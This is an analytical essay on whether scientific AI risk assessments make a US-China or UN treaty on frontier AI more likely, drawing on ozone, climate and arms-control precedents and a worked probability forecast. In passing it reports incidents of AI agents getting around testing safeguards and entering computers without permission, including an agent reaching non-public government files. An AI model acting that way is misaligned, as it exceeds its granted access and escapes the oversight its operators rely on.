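The wording commits the signatories to very little. It asks companies for mandatory testing, although only governments can make a test mandatory. It asks UN members to explore an institution, which they could do without creating one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call is not binding, does not establish an agency and does not specify the thresholds. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency's inspectors have legal powers because governments negotiated a statute and then signed safeguards agreements with the agency.

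Leaders of 20 countries signed the frontier AI control call: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press reports that 22 countries signed are slightly wrong, because the 22 signatures include those of both Finland's president and its prime minister, and von der Leyen's for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The call was still open to other leaders, so another country may have joined by then.

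The signatories are a varied group, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories can have at most about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Although Britain did not sign, Stanciuc notes that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

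The text mentions "leading scientists and executives" but not the AI Safety Report or the UN Panel. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General welcomed both the call and the UN Panel's brief on loss of control, but Støre had begun contacting other governments before the brief appeared.

Accidents may have influenced governments more than either the statements or the assessments. The leaders referred to systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real computers without permission. One of them, the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government website for health statistics, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The same incidents probably alarmed the executives, the researchers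 and the governments, so their warnings should not count as three separate reasons to expect a treaty.

Some of the people who signed these statements also lead the assessments. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the red lines call and the October letter, and he leads both assessments. Maria Ressa, his co-chair on the UN Panel, signed the red lines call. Bengio addressed the Security Council two days after the UN Panel published a brief that made no recommendations. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system and international agreements on safe design. He is entitled to hold both roles, but a forecaster who counted his statements and his assessments separately would count his opinion several times.

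Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke at the same meeting. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This was a considerable change from 2025, when neither signed the red lines call, although supporting an agreement in a speech is much easier than accepting a particular limit.

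### The October letter and the Paris Call

The scientists who wrote to governments on 13 October were responding to the same incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 people from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wanted an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which they thought should eventually become public. In the meantime, they wanted organisations building or testing such models to adopt strict containment immediately, and new frontier models to start out physically disconnected from outside networks ("air-gapped").

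The letter's request is much more practical than the extinction statement, because an inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection but nobody can check whether a government treats extinction as a priority. The request is also narrow enough that someone could support it without believing AI might kill everyone. Even so, Yann LeCun did not sign, since he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. That view seems compatible with supporting better engineering standards, so he may have objected to the international body or to the letter's other claims.

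Four days before the letter, the European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her view suggests that the European Commission saw no urgent need for a new body, even though its president had signed the September call to explore one.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The participants promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also describe incident reporting and verification as urgent. Scientists had raised both in October, but both were also in the September call, which the Paris text cites. The Paris text lists several summits and meetings as earlier efforts, but neither of the two scientific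 assessments and none of the researchers' letters.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries signed the call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had also signed in September, but most of that earlier group did not join this time. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

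The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group that had helped to organise the red lines call, complained that it had no means of enforcement. That is fair, but the companies did make specific promises that outsiders can later check, whereas in 2023 the same executives had agreed only that extinction was worth preventing.

Support for some form of international oversight has grown since the pause letter, but governments still disagree about who should provide it. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Two months earlier, the president of the European Commission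 had asked UN members to explore a body that could verify compliance. Such a body would need far more authority than a forum for discussion.

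## Political attacks on assessments and their effect on treaties

Opponents of a scientific assessment can dispute its findings, accuse its authors of misconduct or bias, or argue that the body that produced it should not exist. None of the best-known attacks on the IPCC clearly stopped a treaty. The US government voted against the UN Panel's members in February 2026, then agreed in September to hold regular talks with China on AI risk. Attacks therefore seem to predict which forums a government will avoid better than they predict whether it will make any agreement.

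How an assessment body can answer a political attack depends on what the attack targets. New evidence can settle a dispute about a finding, at least in principle, and the body can respond to complaints about its authors or procedure by changing them. But a better report will not satisfy a government that thinks the body should not be writing one at all.

### The campaign against Benjamin Santer

The IPCC's finding of a "discernible" human influence on the climate relied on chapter 8 of its 1995 report. After governments met in Madrid that November, the chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, revised it to address their comments and those of reviewers. Critics compared the two versions the following spring and found that he had removed several passages expressing doubt. One deleted sentence said that none of the studies cited had shown clear evidence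 that greenhouse gases in particular had caused the observed changes.

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required him to respond to review comments and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Seitz had a narrow point about procedure, since the rules were vague about who should check late changes. In 1999 the IPCC introduced review editors, who now do part of this checking.

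The campaign had little visible effect on the negotiations. Five weeks after Seitz's article, Timothy Wirth endorsed the report in Geneva and called for a binding target. The oil exporters who disputed the report there had already opposed such targets for years. The US Senate's 1997 resolution against a treaty like Kyoto was about costs and the exemption for developing countries. The campaign may have done less visible harm, for example by making other scientists reluctant to lead a politically sensitive chapter.

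A few years later, the US government helped replace the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, who had led NASA's work on the ozone assessments. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether Watson could be replaced. In April 2002 the Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. The memo may not have caused the change, and many developing countries had their own reasons to prefer Pachauri. Under Pachauri, the IPCC still became more certain that people were causing most of the warming.

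### Refusing to welcome a report

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to that level would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The committee needed consensus, so it dropped the paragraph about the report.

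In October 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait allowed the IPCC to approve the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, although the American delegation said this did not mean it endorsed the findings. At the UN climate talks in Katowice two months later, the four countries seem to have objected mainly to giving those findings official standing in the negotiations.

A week after the quarrel, the same conference still adopted most of the detailed rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. It also welcomed the "timely completion" of the report, wording that committed nobody to the report's contents. In Glasgow in 2021, after the United States had changed presidents, governments put the 45% figure into the conference's decision. The four countries had delayed its official acceptance by three years. The delay probably had little effect on binding commitments, because each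 country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement.

### Leaving the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Leaving the IPCC mainly means sending no delegates and no money, because it is not a treaty. American scientists can still help write its reports, because observer organisations can nominate authors.

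This withdrawal had no obvious effect of its own on the negotiations. The United States had already kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in February 2025 and sent no official delegation to the climate conference in Brazil that November. A later president could send delegates back to the IPCC immediately, but lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require another Senate vote.

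Trump left the scientific body and the treaty with a single order, so this case cannot show that rejecting one leads a government to reject the other. The Bush administration rejected Kyoto but stayed in the IPCC. Its treatment of Kyoto and Watson also didn't mean that it opposed all binding environmental rules. In 2007 it pushed successfully for faster binding cuts in HCFCs, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, under the Montreal Protocol.

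### The American case against the UN Panel

The US Department of Commerce was listed as a backer of the first AI Safety Report in 2025. According to Yoshua Bengio, the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The department did not explain why, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the findings or were withdrawing from international projects in general. Britain, China and the European Union still backed the report, which came out on time.

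The United States objected to the UN Panel. The General Assembly had created it in August 2025 without a vote, but when the Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

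Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she appealed to national sovereignty and argued that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle AI, because it will help decide which countries are richest and strongest this century. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

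Lovelace also objected that the UN had not chosen the members transparently. She warned that authoritarian governments might use international bodies to spread their model of a surveillance society. She said the United States would not give such bodies authority over AI, but would speed up innovation at home and work with "like-minded nations" that shared its values.

Many of the UN Panel's supporters hope that its findings will lead to international rules on AI. At the same meeting, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, recalled their call for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. If the findings do lead to such rules, a government that opposes them has good reason to oppose the Panel, even though the Panel has no authority over AI and may only review research, not prescribe policy.

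The worry about authoritarian influence is also reasonable. Members serve in a personal capacity, but this gives limited protection to a scientist whose government punishes dissent. The Panel's main findings show little sign of such influence so far. Its warnings about fast progress and weak control do not obviously favour China or Russia, which have AI programmes of their own.

The complaint about selection is partly justified. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, but the Assembly voted on the chosen 40 as a single list. Britain's delegate did not oppose the Panel but urged its members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

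Ukraine objected to only one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Ukraine still supported the Panel and joined the European Union and other countries in a statement welcoming it. The UN could have met Ukraine's objection by replacing Neznamov, but a change of members would not have answered the American claim that the UN should not be doing this work.

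The United States also raised its objection five months before the UN Panel published anything. The objection therefore cannot have been a response to the panel's findings, and later findings are unlikely to change the US position.

### Talks with China

Trump repeated the American position at the UN on 22 September. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the people who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying the same of AI. He was attacking the people giving the warnings, and he put AI on the same side of American party politics as climate change.

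Three days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

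The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up the incident channel.

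Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The word "major" would also let a government decide that a single drone strike does not qualify.

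The understanding had no obvious effect on the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. The talks ended hours after Bessent's interview, without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty.

On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which reported no major breakthrough.

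Trump was more worried about AI in November than he had sounded in September. He was also facing a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His worry and the outages probably influenced him more than any assessment did.

The rivalry continued throughout. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. But military contacts increased. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November. The two sides were also slowly finalising a memorandum on preventing military accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

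### Whether rejecting a body means rejecting agreement

In 2026 the United States opposed the UN Panel, did not join the September call for control of frontier AI or the Paris Call, and objected to the November resolution on the UN's role. Because these refusals have been fairly consistent, its opposition to the UN Panel is good evidence that, under Trump, it will not ratify an AI treaty negotiated through the UN.

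That hostility is much weaker evidence about an agreement with China. The United States can reject any wording it dislikes in talks between two governments, but it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. This may explain how Trump could object to authoritarian influence at the UN and still negotiate with Beijing.

A bilateral agreement could matter more than a UN treaty, because the United States and China have most of the world's advanced computing power. But the two governments have not accepted a binding commitment on AI. Either president could end the dialogue and the incident channel without breaking a treaty.

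President Biden's government supported the AI Safety Report, but it did not get noticeably further with China than President Trump's, which rejected two international assessments. American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Trump's understanding with Xi covers more weapons but is less well documented. Two presidents are too few to show whether supporting assessments helps an American government reach agreements with China.

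### Whether more science would help

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research can deepen a political dispute. Different disciplines study different parts of a complicated problem. Plant geneticists, for example, may emphasise how a new gene improves a crop, while ecologists emphasise how it might spread to other plants. Both can be right, so supporters and opponents of genetically modified crops can each cite sound research, and further studies give both sides more to cite.

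According to Sarewitz, the argument then appears to be about facts, although the two sides really disagree about values. Politicians can postpone a decision by asking for more research, and nobody has to admit which interests or values they would sacrifice. He thinks governments should debate these values openly and settle the disagreement through politics. Scientists can then help carry out the decision and check whether it works.

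Research on public opinion gives his argument some support. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults and found that those with better scientific and numerical skills were more divided about climate change. People seem to use such skills partly to defend their own group's position. The survey covered individuals, though, and governments have advisers whose job is to tell them when they are wrong.

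Two governments that disagree about limits on AI can also both find support in the AI assessments without misquoting them. One that wants rapid development can cite the successful screening for eye disease in India, or the practical obstacles that still face an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, while one that wants limits can cite the breach of Hugging Face.

The ozone case is the best counterexample to Sarewitz's argument because it shows that research can influence a divided government. The US government was divided over strong controls in 1987 but still led the negotiations, and a cost-benefit study by the Council of Economic Advisers strengthened the case for the controls.

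Sarewitz could answer that officials in 1987 mostly shared the relevant values. Both sides regarded skin cancer deaths and costs to industry as bad, so a study comparing the two could change minds. Acid rain also fits his advice, because European governments agreed to cut emissions before they used the RAINS model to divide up the next round of cuts.

The dispute over AI is partly about facts, such as whether developers can keep control of more capable systems. But the American objection to the UN Panel is about who should have authority over AI, which no experiment can settle. Scientists could probably help more with the incident channel, because the two governments have already decided they want one. They still need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to tell whether one has happened.

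## How much an assessment should change a forecast of a treaty

Agreement between the AI assessments should raise a forecast of a binding treaty only slightly, because the experts would probably have reached similar conclusions whether or not a treaty was coming. With plausible but invented numbers, this agreement raises a 5% forecast to 6.3%. Commitments by governments should raise the forecast more, because governments are much less likely to make them when no treaty is coming.

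### The cases side by side

People who hope that the United States and China will cooperate on AI often point to older treaties. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites ozone, disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that very different states have tackled together. It also says that states cooperate when they see a self-interest in it. The cases are better evidence for that claim than for the idea that states will cooperate on AI because they cooperated on earlier threats.

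| Case | First major international assessment | Start of negotiation | Binding text | Years from assessment to text | Scientific agreement at signature | Cost of compliance | Leading states | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain (Helsinki Protocol) | 1977 | After 1979 | 1985 | 8 | Sulphur crosses borders and harms lakes | Moderate | Britain and the United States stayed out | Yes |
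| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 1979 | 1986 | 1987 | 8 | The mechanism, but not the size of the loss | Low for the United States | The United States led and Europe followed | Mostly |
| Climate (Kyoto Protocol) | 1990 | 1995 | 1997 | 7 | A "discernible" human influence | High | The United States never ratified and China had no target | Mostly |
| Mercury | 2002 | 2009 | 2013 | 11 | Harm to health and travel through the air | Low for the United States | The United States, China and India dropped their opposition | Partly |
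| Forests | 1948 | 1992 | None | – | The extent and causes of loss, less on harm abroad | High for forested countries | Malaysia and India resisted | Yes, largely by satellite |
| Plastics | 2021 | 2022 | None yet | – | Harm to the seas | High for producers | Divided | Partly |
| Partial Test Ban | 1958 | 1958 | 1963 | 5 | Fallout is harmful, but by how much was disputed | Low | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain wrote it | Yes |
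| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1967 | 1965 | 1968 | 1 | The bomb's effects | Low for the nuclear powers | The United States and Soviet Union drafted it | Yes, at civil plants |
| Biological weapons | 1969 | 1969 | 1972 | 3 | The effects are hard to control | Low | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain joined | No |
| Landmines | None | 1996 | 1997 | – | Injuries recorded by surgeons and aid workers | Low for most members | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | Partly |
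| Autonomous weapons | None | 2014 (discussions only) | None | – | A description of the weapons | High in military terms | Russia and the United States opposed a treaty | With difficulty |
| AI and human rights (Council of Europe) | None | 2022 | 2024 | – | Nothing specific on advanced AI | Low | The United States signed, but China and Russia took no part | Only from members' own reports |
| Limits on advanced AI | 2025 | Not begun | None | – | What systems can do, but not the chance of catastrophe | Unknown, possibly high | The United States rejects UN rules but talks to China | Untested |

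In five of these cases, governments accepted specific obligations and the most important states joined: ozone, mercury, the partial test ban, non-proliferation and biological weapons. Forests, plastics and autonomous weapons are clear failures so far, and so is climate, because Kyoto never limited American or Chinese emissions. The other treaties had mixed results because leading states stayed out or the obligations were light.

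The treaty cost the leading states little in all five successes, while in all four failures some important states expected it to cost them a lot. Whether these states supported the treaty also separates the successes from the failures, but that is less informative because a treaty counts as a success here only if they joined. Governments also tend to oppose treaties they expect to be expensive, so we can't tell from these cases whether cost or support matters more.

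Scientific agreement is a much poorer guide. In 1997 climate scientists were at roughly the stage ozone scientists had reached ten years earlier, but the results were very different. The interval between assessment and treaty doesn't help either. It ranges from one year to eleven, and in the one-year case governments were already negotiating the treaty when the experts reported.

The ability to check on other countries also has a mixed record as a predictor of treaties. Satellite images show deforestation, but there is no forest treaty, while governments banned biological weapons without any inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that belief in a danger can make governments accept checks. On this account, countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up some sovereignty and admitted international inspectors because they were convinced that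 nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. An assessment could help a treaty by convincing governments of a danger. But Khrushchev kept resisting inspections even after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed inspections on the countries giving up the bomb, not on the superpowers that drafted it.

Nine clear results are far too few to prove any of this. Only four are failures, so reclassifying one of them on any given feature changes the share of failures with that feature by 25 percentage points. Anyone who fills in the cost column also knows the outcomes, and may rate a treaty as cheap because governments signed it. European chemical companies did not think the ozone treaty was cheap in 1987. Most of the cases are also well known, which introduces selection bias.

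If cost and the leading states' position matter most, an AI treaty looks difficult to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Another scientific finding about the hazard would not remove that obstacle, because the dispute is over which country is ahead.

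### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that the United States and China will both ratify a treaty with specific limits on advanced AI by 2035. All numbers in this example are illustrative. She thinks the assessments would converge in 90% of futures with such a treaty and 70% of futures without one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.29.

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 would contain the treaty, and the assessments would converge in 45 of those. They would also converge in 665 of the 950 futures without a treaty. If the forecaster learns that the assessments have converged, 710 futures remain possible and 45 of them contain the treaty, so the probability of a treaty is 6.3%. If the assessments fail to converge, 290 futures remain and five contain the treaty, so the probability is 1.7%.

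The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 1.29 gives 0.068, which converts back to a probability of 6.3%.

A failure to converge changes the forecast more than convergence does because it is more surprising. The forecaster already thought convergence was 71% likely, so she learns little when it happens.

American endorsement of the assessment would be a rarer sign. If it happens in 60% of the futures with a treaty and 15% of those without, it is four times as likely with a treaty, and seeing it would raise the forecast from 5% to 17.4%. Endorsement isn't certain even in the futures with a treaty, because a president could make a deal with China and ignore the scientists. It can also happen without a treaty, since a government may support the science and never get one, as Biden's did.

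Without the endorsement, the forecast falls to 2.4%. The United States has declined to support either of the current assessments, but a forecaster who knew this when she chose 5% has already counted it and should not lower her forecast again. The two assessments had largely agreed by September 2026, so their agreement should not lead anyone who chose a starting figure after that to raise it to 6.3%.

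Some evidence supports a figure as high as 70% for convergence without a treaty. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, US and Chinese researchers worked together more closely on AI governance while their governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. Scientists who share methods and vocabulary can agree on many things without diplomats' help.

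### Counting two reports as one and a bit

A forecaster might treat the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report as two separate signs, each with a ratio of 1.29. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.65, which raises the forecast to 8.0%.

That overstates the evidence. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the first report's conclusions don't help predict the second's once we know whether a treaty is coming. Here they help a lot, because Bengio co-leads both efforts, which use much of the same data. Once the first report had warned of serious risks, the second was likely to do so too, whether or not a treaty was coming. If the chance of a second warning was 95% with a treaty and 93% without, the second report has a ratio of only 1.02, and the two reports together raise the forecast to 6.5%.

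A third report by the same people would add even less. A report by scientists who used different data and had good reason to disagree could justify something close to the full 1.29, which is still small.

### Which assumptions matter

Each row below changes one number in the original example and keeps the rest.

| Change | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if the assessments converge | Forecast if they do not |
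|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Starting forecast of 1% | 1.29 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Starting forecast of 20% | 1.29 | 24.3% | 7.7% |
| Convergence in 100% of futures with a treaty | 1.43 | 7.0% | 0% |
| Convergence in 75% of futures with a treaty | 1.07 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Convergence in 90% of futures without a treaty | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Convergence in 50% of futures without a treaty | 1.80 | 8.7% | 1.0% |
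| Convergence in 10% of futures without a treaty | 9.00 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

The starting forecast largely determines the final one. Two people who start at 1% and 20% will still be far apart after reading the same assessments, so they should probably debate American and Chinese interests rather than the assessments.

The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how often assessments converge when no treaty is coming. If they converge 70% of the time in such cases, the forecast rises only to 7.0%, even if convergence precedes every treaty. The forecast would rise a lot only if experts seldom agreed unless governments were about to act, and the climate reports make that very hard to believe.

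The share of treaties that follow convergence matters much more when the assessments disagree. The arms control cases suggest that convergence isn't necessary, so a treaty may still be possible despite lasting disagreement. Governments banned landmines without any panel, and the superpowers had agreed on non-proliferation before the UN's experts reported. If AI resembles those cases, 75% may be a better estimate of that share than 90%, and a failure to converge would lower the forecast only to 4.2%.

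In those two cases, though, nobody doubted the harm, so governments agreed about it without needing a report. The test ban is better evidence, because scientists still disagreed about the cancer risk from fallout while governments were under pressure to stop testing.

A serious accident could also persuade governments to agree to a treaty while experts still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 30% chance by 2035, which is high enough that a forecaster should not treat expert agreement as the only way to a treaty.

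### Signs that should count for more

Some developments in or around an assessment would be much more informative than its agreement with another one. In rough order of how far they should move a forecast, they are:

1. a negotiating mandate that cites the report
2. approval of the text by governments, including the United States and China
3. findings on how to verify limits
4. a quantified danger level

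A mandate ranks first because governments adopt it and it commits them to talks. Suppose they adopt one by 2030 in 60% of the futures with a treaty by 2035 and in 6% of the others. A mandate would then be ten times as likely in the futures with a treaty, so its adoption would raise a forecast of 5% to 34%. Most of that increase comes from the mandate itself, while the citation helps show whether the science contributed. But a mandate doesn't guarantee that its supporters will join the treaty. In the closest example, the United States supported the Geneva Declaration of 1996 but then stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

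The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September does not count as a mandate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this kind of dialogue as "not a negotiation at all", because each side would explain how it assesses and handles particular risks. The dialogue might lead to shared understandings, but these would not be formal commitments.

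Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, so the procedure would have to change before they could. If the United States agreed to such a change, a forecaster would learn more from that reversal than from the text the delegates then approved. Later approvals would be weaker evidence, because governments that routinely approve the IPCC's summaries have still disputed them afterwards.

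Findings on verification would remove a practical obstacle, but scientists can publish them without any government's permission, so the findings alone reveal little about what governments want. They would rank higher, perhaps above approval, if the United States and China let researchers test monitoring methods in working data centres. Negotiators would not need to settle every detail of verification before agreeing on a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But good monitoring has not been enough to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force.

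A quantified danger level would give negotiators a number to write into a treaty, as critical loads did for sulphur in 1994. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that countries cooperate better when they know where the danger begins. A danger level still ranks last because a number alone doesn't oblige countries to act, as the IPCC's figures for emissions cuts have shown.

Countries would find it easier to agree on a number for one kind of capability than for catastrophe in general. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an Indian Express opinion column published after the September summit, suggests that common testing methods could help the US and China agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities. According to the column, this is less feasible than a channel for reporting incidents, and the two governments are unlikely to limit AI development itself.

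### Published forecasts of an agreement

Most published forecasts are about the United States and China rather than the whole world. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives a reason for this focus, noting that, according to some proposals, a treaty between two countries is more feasible in the short term than one among many.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, has two questions with almost the same wording. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both countries will be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks only whether both will have signed one. The October figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists both questions.

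| Outcome | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both party to a treaty by 2030 | 20% | 16% |
| Both party to a treaty by 2035 | 30% | 25% |
| Both have signed a treaty before 2030 | 35% | 26% |
| Both have signed a treaty before 2035 | 58% | 40% |
| Both have signed a treaty before 2040 | 70% | 50% |

Signing rightly gets a higher probability than being a party, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. Both questions are much broader than the outcome in the worked example. A treaty that required the two countries to report large training runs to each other might count as monitoring, even if it set no limits.

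The forecasts fell even though scientific assessment advanced between the two dates, when Bengio's team published the first full AI Safety Report and the General Assembly created the UN Panel. The forecast for a signature before 2035 dropped from 58% to 40%, which roughly halved the odds. Whatever caused that drop had a much larger effect than a ratio of 1.29 would. The groups were small, with 22 people on the first question and 26 on the second in October, so one or two people changing their minds could explain part of the fall.

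Forecasters give lower probabilities to narrower questions. In early June 2026, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance to "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. At about the same time, 144 forecasters on another Metaculus list gave a 9% chance to the two countries reaching "an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029". The second probability is higher despite the earlier deadline, probably because an agreement need not be a treaty and a limit on frontier AI could be looser than a limit on AGI.

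Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a much stricter question, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. It requires binding or enforced limits on frontier training, with real means of enforcement. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt them, or a smaller coalition must adopt them and commit to enforcing them on everyone else. In March 2026 the market's probability of this happening by the end of 2033 was 23%. That is surprisingly high next to the Metaculus figures, even allowing for its later deadline, but only nine people had traded on it. In another Manifold market that month, *AI singularity props*, the price implied a 6% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2027 to restrict frontier research because of extinction risk.

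All these figures predate the attack on Hugging Face, the September dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting, any of which could have changed them. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written days before the dialogue was announced, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Forecasters expect weaker or purely national measures much sooner. In October 2025, Metaculus gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international AI safety organisation before 2029, according to the related questions listed beside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023). Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI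 system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released both models.
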